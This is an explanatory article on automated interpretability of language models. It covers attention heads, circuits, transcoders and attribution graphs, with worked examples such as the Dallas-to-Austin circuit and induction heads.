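# Automated explanation of attention heads, circuits and attribution graphs

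## What are attention heads, features and circuits, and why are labels for single neurons not enough?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another language model do. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Most work so far has explained one neuron at a time. A language model reads the texts that make the neuron respond and summarizes them in a phrase such as "legal clauses". Newer work tries to explain larger units: attention heads, which carry information from one word to another; circuits, which are sets of components that produce a behavior together; and attribution graphs, which map the internal steps behind one output.

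### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. If rᵢ is the stream at one token position after layer i, then

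rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention part and mᵢ the output of its MLP part (short for "multi-layer perceptron", a small conventional neural network). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely continuation.

Because layers only add to the stream, a layer near the end can use what a layer near the start wrote, even if nothing in between touched it. Anyone tracing a computation therefore has to consider connections between any two layers.

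An MLP layer works within one token position. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down into the stream. Each number in this larger set is a neuron. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

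Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head takes information from the stream at some positions and adds it to the stream at another. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head can be separated into a QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them.

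### Neurons, features and transcoders

The standard objection to labeling single neurons is that they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

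Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate concepts that are spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and a feature often corresponds to something a person can name. However, these features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. Each one is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following its influence produces either an unmanageably large circuit or one that mixes up what holds for this input with what holds in general. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with the transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the whole MLP layer, from input to output, with few units active at once. An analyst can then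 read the connection from one feature to the next largely from the weights.

The imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained a variant whose features can write to all later layers. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model with the largest version of this variant, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question of whether learned features are necessary for tracing circuits. It traced circuits directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. On a test of subject–verb agreement (does "The parents" lead to "are" or "is"?), about a hundred neurons were enough to control the behavior. Neurons did worse than features in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output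 after the projection back into the residual stream. Using the activations before that projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer a possible reason in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which examines 13 publicly available transcoders. Many transcoder features have input and output weights that closely match those of a single neuron. These features account for roughly half or more of the feature activity in late layers, and they recur when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start, whereas the other features vary much more from run to run. Transcoder features do better than neurons on narrow concepts, however. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching unit and checked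 whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for close to none with neurons. A neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as a feature's, but its weaker ones are less so. The choice of unit is therefore unsettled, and "feature" below means either a learned direction or a single neuron that an analysis treats as one node.

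### Finding a circuit and explaining it

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph of a model's components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a given task. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or individual features.

Researchers show that a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over a dataset. Steering multiplies the activity by some factor, or fixes it at a chosen value, to see which way the output moves. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on "The parents" with a single component's activity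 copied from the run on "The parent". If the prediction shifts from "are" towards "is", that component carries information about grammatical number.

The same operations serve to grade a circuit as a whole. Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit C and measure how much of the behavior survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the behavior averaged over examples (for agreement, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one), M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate node ablated. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1. It should also be complete, meaning that ablating the circuit and keeping the rest lowers m to its value for ∅.

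Searching for such subgraphs, usually called localization, was once slow manual work and is now largely automatic. The ACDC algorithm (2023) prunes the full graph edge by edge, discarding the edges that change the output least when patched. Later methods use gradients to approximate each edge's effect, which takes much less compute. The *MIB* benchmark (2025) compares localization methods on common tasks, and the *CircuitKIT* software library (2026) packages thirteen such methods.

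Automatic discovery can find different circuits for the same task, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, and rarer tokens gave larger ones. Yet a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model, and parts found in only one condition also worked in the others. So different circuits may describe the same computation, and anyone who explains a discovered circuit is explaining one of several that would have worked.

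Localizing a circuit also identifies only its components, not what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give the example of a two-layer transformer that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Localization identifies the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. Explaining the circuit means working out that the MLP marks each token as an x or not, and that the head averages those marks over the sequence so far. Khan and colleagues describe explanation as still largely manual. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list the fully automatic description of arbitrary circuits as an open challenge.

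### What a neuron's label leaves out

The natural starting point for automating that step is the method for neurons that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to every MLP neuron in the company's GPT-2 XL. They ran a large body of text through the model and recorded the excerpts where each neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, wrote a short label for each neuron based on those excerpts. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using only the label and a fresh text to predict the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

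The scores themselves are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on sparse-autoencoder features of a small model, changing one choice at a time. The random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the ten best-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another.

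Even a label with a perfect score would describe only the texts on which the neuron fires. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The label "periods" fits equally well whether the neuron signals that the next word should begin with a capital letter or advances a count of sentences.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and finance and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these facts suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. Across several models, they compared labels written from activating texts with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. Labels from activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, labels from promoted tokens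 were generally better at predicting its effect on the output, and labels that used both kinds of evidence did best overall. Combining the evidence solves only part of the problem, because the label still doesn't describe the other units involved.

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows what labels for single features still leave out. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which uses a made-up name, and the model correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different spellings and contexts. The label "the word digital" would be accurate for all three but nearly useless here, because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt. The three features promote others that stand for "say D in the right place", and these help to activate features for "say DA" and "say DAG".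 The words "Analytics" and "Group" contribute through parallel paths. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features affected the "say DA" features.

Even the best list of labels would not contain that account. The label "say DA" doesn't show that the feature depends on two separate words earlier in the prompt. The labels also omit the attention heads, which carry the information from those words to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it.

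### What an explanation should let a reader predict

A good explanation of an attention head should let a reader predict which positions the head will attend to in an unfamiliar text and what it will copy from them. It should also give some idea of what the model would get wrong without the head.

An explanation of a circuit has to hold across a whole task, and researchers test it by changing part of the circuit and observing the effect. Suppose a researcher runs the running-fraction model on a ten-token sequence and replaces the MLP's output at one x with its output for another letter. If the explanation is right, the fraction at the tenth position should fall by one tenth. A researcher could not predict the size of that drop from a vaguer description, such as "these components track the letter x".

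An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so its explanation makes narrower predictions, but they can be just as precise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph indicated that the model first identifies Texas and then combines it with the request for a capital. If so, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to California's capital, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. They made the swap, and the model answered "Sacramento".

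## What is an attribution graph, and what does an analyst do with one by hand?

Software first builds the attribution graph for a prompt. A person then reads the graph, labels and groups its nodes, and tests the resulting hypothesis on the model, as in the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". Most later work builds graphs using the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which follows the same core logic as the earlier method of Dunefsky and colleagues. The open-source implementation, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

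### Building the graph

The software first runs the model normally on one prompt, records the activity of every layer, and selects which outputs to explain. By default, circuit-tracer selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they already make up 95% of the probability.

The software then replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder. Because transcoders are imperfect, mistakes in early layers would feed into later ones and might change the model's answer. To prevent this, the software adds back whatever the transcoders missed at each layer and token position. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. On this one prompt, its activity and logits match the original model's exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. An analyst can't interpret them.

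Two other parts of the model are still nonlinear: the attention pattern, which sets how much each head draws from each position, and normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before it enters a layer. The software freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of the activity of earlier nodes, and the only nonlinearity left is the feature's own activation threshold.

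Arora and colleagues use the raw neurons instead of transcoders. In the Llama model they study, part of each neuron's nonlinear function multiplies the neuron's input by a gate between 0 and 1, so they freeze that gate as well. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, they halve the gradient, which keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer. This version needs no error nodes for the MLP layers because it doesn't use a trained approximation of them.

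The graph now has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the input to t changes for each unit of that activation. The weight w counts only direct paths, which run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. For each target, one backward pass (the standard way of computing derivatives in a neural network) gives all the incoming edges at once. These edges add up to the target's input, so within the replacement model they account for it completely.

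Long prompts activate many features, so the full graph may not fit in memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan words in advance, therefore computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features.

### Ranking and pruning the nodes

A feature may have a weak direct edge to the output and still matter a great deal through other features. Arora and colleagues therefore give each node v an attribution score that covers all its paths to the output:

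score(v) = a(v) × ∂m/∂a(v)

Here m is the quantity to explain, such as the logit for "Austin" or the sum of the five highest logits. The derivative comes from the linear replacement model. They keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of m.

In an invented three-node graph, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4. Its weight is 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature and 0.25 directly to the "Austin" logit. The weight from "say Austin" to the logit is 1.5.

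- The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If nothing else feeds "say Austin", its activation is also 2.
- The edge from "say Austin" to the logit is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The direct edge from "Texas" to the logit is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the logit is 3 + 1 = 4.
- The score of "say Austin" is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The score of "Texas" is 4 × (0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 4.

The whole logit depends on "Texas", but "Texas" would look like a minor contributor if judged only by its direct edge. The two scores add up to more than the logit because three of the four units pass through both features.

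Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by a related quantity, influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering any node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, then A² covers all paths of two steps, A³ all paths of three, and the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "say Austin" has an influence of 0.75 on the logit and "Texas" has 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Because influence ignores signs, a feature that lowers the answer's logit can rank as high as one that raises it.

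Pruning keeps the top-ranked nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

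### How much of the computation does the graph cover?

An attribution graph explains less when more of the computation runs through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both between 0 and 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's immediate input that comes from tokens and features, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence.

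Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to a logit, and error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A longer chain with the same share of error at each step has a lower replacement score but the same completeness.

This helps to explain a result from Ameisen and colleagues, who compared cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, with ordinary per-layer ones. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders gave nearly the same completeness score (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with them and 3.7 without.

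The scores also show what pruning costs, if pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt asking for the acronym of a made-up security group, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Pruning threshold (share of influence kept) | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness can be high even when errors interrupt most paths from the prompt to the answer. A graph can also have a low replacement score but still account well for the last few steps, which may be the ones an analyst cares about.

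Neither score shows whether the original model computes its answer the same way as the replacement. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, and a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated Copenhagen features into features of the first layer, which makes it much easier to read but removes the loop. If the original model has such a loop, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

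To check graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the graph was 0.72. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, at least for the short-range effects they measured.

The scores also don't apply to the small diagram that an analyst publishes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior their diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary nodes, such as features that mark an addition prompt as a math problem.

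### Explaining the Dallas graph by hand

The analyst starts by opening the pruned graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in an interactive viewer and clicking on a node. The viewer lists the node's strongest inputs and outputs, the texts that most activate its feature, and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses.

Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to a particular word or a few related ones. Many features in late layers are also easy because they promote a particular word, and they get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so the analyst may also need to look at what they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

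Human labels can also be wrong. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues checked the labels they had written from example texts by charting each feature's response to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. No comparable check exists for most features of ordinary language.

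The analyst next groups nodes that play the same role into supernodes. In the Dallas graph of Lindsey and colleagues, these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping takes judgment, because the right group depends on the prompt. For example, one of the Texas features fires on text about law and government in Texas. It can join the other Texas features here, where its legal side is irrelevant, but it might need its own group on a prompt about Texan courts. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to form groups automatically by clustering features on their output weights or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later pipelines automate this step.

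The analyst can now draw a reduced graph with one box per supernode. To get the edge between two boxes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the rescaled edges from the source group to each member of the target group, then average over those members, giving less weight to members that get most of their input from within their own group.

In the reduced graph for Dallas, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". The full graph also has direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model does reason in two steps but also uses this shortcut.

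Finally, the analyst tests the diagram by steering the original model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured anything, then suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

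These results fit the diagram, but some of the agreement is automatic. Up to a chosen layer, the software holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values, so knock-on effects can't build up there. Because the attention patterns are also frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another within that range has to match the graph. The informative results are the effects after that layer, especially the change in the model's answer. The choice of settings also makes the test easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues often need strong negative multiples to change an answer, and they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore much better evidence for the direction of an arrow than for its size.

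The best reason to trust the Dallas circuit is that other groups found it in other models. Hanna and colleagues labeled a graph for Google's Gemma-2 2B by hand and sorted 19 nodes, six of them under "Texas", into five supernodes. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and that of the California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

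Arora and colleagues started from an automatically traced circuit of 257 raw neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Steering a single "say a capital" neuron could also switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of 50 questions of the same type. The match is striking because the two studies used different models and units of analysis, but Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and set aside more than nine-tenths of the traced neurons in finding them.

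### How long the manual work takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can spot a graph's key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites the same work for its figure of one to two researcher-hours per fully annotated graph. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, quotes an estimate of about two hours for an experienced analyst, from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and graphs. These figures are practitioners' impressions, not measured times.

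Those hours produce only a small set of grouped features. Patel and colleagues examined 15 human-annotated graphs distributed with circuit-tracer and found that each grouped about 34 features into six or seven supernodes, on average. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies they published are successes.

Analyzing a thousand graphs at two hours each would take one person about a year of full-time work. Hanna and colleagues call labeling and grouping "highly manual processes" and suggest that they may need to be scaled up to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

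### What the graph leaves out

Some gaps come from the construction itself, and no amount of careful labeling can fill them.

Error nodes are the most visible limitation of attribution graphs. Even the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. Errors can dominate on unusual text. In one example, the model refuses a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognized the request as harmful.

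The standard graph also shows only active features, but a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An analyst has to know about the suppressed features to explain why the model answered a question at all. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

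A graph is valid for only one prompt, because the error corrections, attention patterns and normalization values all come from a single run. An analyst also can't rely on finding the same nodes in the next graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word was active in only some of the contexts, so a "say during" supernode would contain different features from one prompt to the next.

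The frozen attention patterns cause the most serious gap. The graph shows what information moves between positions, but not why the attention heads move it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which the model correctly answers with "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year, because that knowledge affects the answer by determining where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" for prompts like this one. Newer tools, including one that Neuronpedia hosts, also trace the attention patterns in the graph.

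## Why is an attention head harder to describe than a neuron?

Attention heads move information between positions in a text, so an analyst has to describe the heads to explain why the information moves. Labeling a neuron mainly requires describing what makes it fire, while labeling a head requires describing both a relation between two positions and what the head moves from one to the other.

### The two halves of a head

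Elhage and colleagues write a head's computation in two parts. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The QK circuit, the matrix W_QᵀW_K, gives each pair of positions a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Position i, which receives the information, supplies the query. Position j, where the information comes from, supplies the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

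A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

Here k runs over position i and every earlier position. The OV circuit, the matrix W_O W_V, determines what the head adds to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If B came after A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. Take the text "Aunt Sally phoned. Aunt", which has five tokens including the full stop, with invented numbers:

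1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally" it writes the feature "the previous token was Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the feature "this token is Aunt" is active. The induction head's QK circuit matches it with the feature at "Sally". If both features have an activation of 2 and the QK weight between them is 1, the score is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Let the other four scores be 0.
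3. Softmax gives "Sally" an attention weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or about 0.93, and each of the other tokens about 0.02.
4. The OV circuit converts "Sally" into "say Sally", which raises the logit for "Sally".

This account in terms of features follows the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). If the aunt's name were Sue, the attention weights would stay the same and the head would promote "Sue" instead. Without the previous-token head, all five scores would be 0 and each token would get a weight of 0.2. So the right label for an induction head is a rule with blanks, and the rule works only because of another head. Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word associations don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

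Splitting the work between two circuits also produces characteristic mistakes. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in one-layer models, and a full description of a head should predict them.

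### Why top-activating texts do not carry over

OpenAI's method for explaining neurons starts by ranking texts by how strongly they activate the neuron. A head has no equivalent number to rank texts by. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron has 1,000 activations, but a head has 500,500 attention weights, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token.

The largest attention weight isn't a reliable measure of how active a head is. The weights for each position have to sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has no relevant information to move. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the first token when the current token has no earlier copy, and that they move very little information from it. A weight close to 1 can therefore mean that the head is idle. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the size of the vector that the head would carry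 from that position. The code for Anthropic's *headvis*, a viewer for attention heads, uses a simpler method and leaves out the first position when it computes a head's maximum attention.

A head's output is also harder to summarize. A neuron always adds the same vector, so an analyst can list the tokens it promotes. A head can write in many independent directions, often 64 or 128, and what it promotes depends on the token it attends to. Even a complete list of the tokens at both positions may not explain the output, because earlier heads may have brought in information from other positions, as the previous-token head does at "Sally".

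### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports findings from using the HeadVis viewer on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user starts from a scatter plot of all the heads, arranged by measures such as the induction score, the average attention from a head to the token that literal induction would pick out. Clicking on a head shows texts where it is active, and hovering over a token shows where the head attends from there. Other panels list the tokens that give or receive the most attention and plot the head's queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions. The full version also accepts new sentences and breaks an attention score down into pairs of features. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia had added more than 36,000 heads from 37 models to the viewer.

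The easiest of the four heads was a kind of induction head. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The QK circuit matches an "ee" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows the same sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. All the unusual behavior is in the QK circuit, so a label based only on what the head copies would miss it.

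Anthropic researchers already knew the next head as a "line width" head. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track how long the current line is. Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words that are split into pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs, and they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

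The attention patterns and the feature pairs both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues put each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Even in this fairly clean case, someone who wrote a label from the examples would have got the boundary wrong and had no reason to suspect it.

Earlier work had identified an "answer selection" head, which attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The texts that activate it most include dialogue but no multiple-choice questions, and the plots show one continuous cloud with no clusters. The OV circuit always copies whatever is at the attended token. The QK circuit seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce it. The features involved differ between texts, but the head's key weights map features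 for several kinds of "relevant content" close together, even though these features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one very general role. They aren't convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and their description is too vague to be proven wrong. They point out that a grader model could check a precise text description against every example and flag those that don't fit.

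The last head is the hardest to read. It attends between places and people, but often not between the ones that obviously belong together. For example, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. To test this, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because the head's weights reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, they point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means identical and −1 opposite). After the head converts them into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries.

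On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the examples weren't about places, and others had no odd one out. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had carried features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries in its place, the median weight was 0.27. So the suppression happened here too, but no one could have seen it from the tokens alone.

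Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behavior on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". They picked their four heads because they were interesting, so the sample can't establish how rare a match is, but it does show that the mismatch takes different forms. The line-width head has other functions unrelated to line width, whereas answer selection looks like a special case of something broader. A description based on one task would be wrong about both heads, and listing more tasks would fix only the description of the line-width head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects on similar grounds to the common practice of naming heads after the task on which researchers found them.

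### How many heads have several roles?

An older and broader count comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of the heads in each layer. For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected by hand the ten features most closely tied to that head. All ten were closely related to one another in only 14 heads, which suggested that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

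They confirmed this for one head without using the autoencoders. Its top features included copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. On test sets for each task, ablating this head raised the model's error more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on human judgment about whether ten features are related. Kissane and colleagues note that they may have missed patterns by looking at the wrong level of abstraction. For example, the features of the answer-selection head in Haiku look unrelated until someone thinks of "relevant content" as what they share. The autoencoders also describe only what the heads write and leave out the QK circuit.

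Two heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer. Kissane and colleagues took real texts in which at least two tokens in a row repeated before the token to be copied, and changed the earlier of the two so that only one still matched. One head's average attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43. Both heads fit the label, but the first mostly needs a match of more than one token.

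Researchers can describe a single head thoroughly, at least in a small model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the main role of one head in GPT-2 small, across the model's whole training distribution, is to make the model less likely to repeat a word it was about to copy. The study checked this account against the head's QK and OV weights but couldn't fully explain its queries.

Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of a transcoder for attention layers. Existing attempts use features that each write in a single direction, so they split a behavior like induction, which can copy any token, into many separate features. A behavior might also be spread across several heads, none of which can be understood alone, a possibility called attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report work on it in *Progress on Attention*. A year later, Luger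 and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

An analyst can get around part of the problem by explaining one attention score at a time. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features fₘ with activations aₘ, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features gₙ with activations bₙ, then

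score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gₙ) + terms for biases and errors

Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so the analyst can rank the pairs by the size of their terms. The 2 × 2 × 1 in the "Aunt Sally" example is one of these terms. A pair with a negative term reduces attention.

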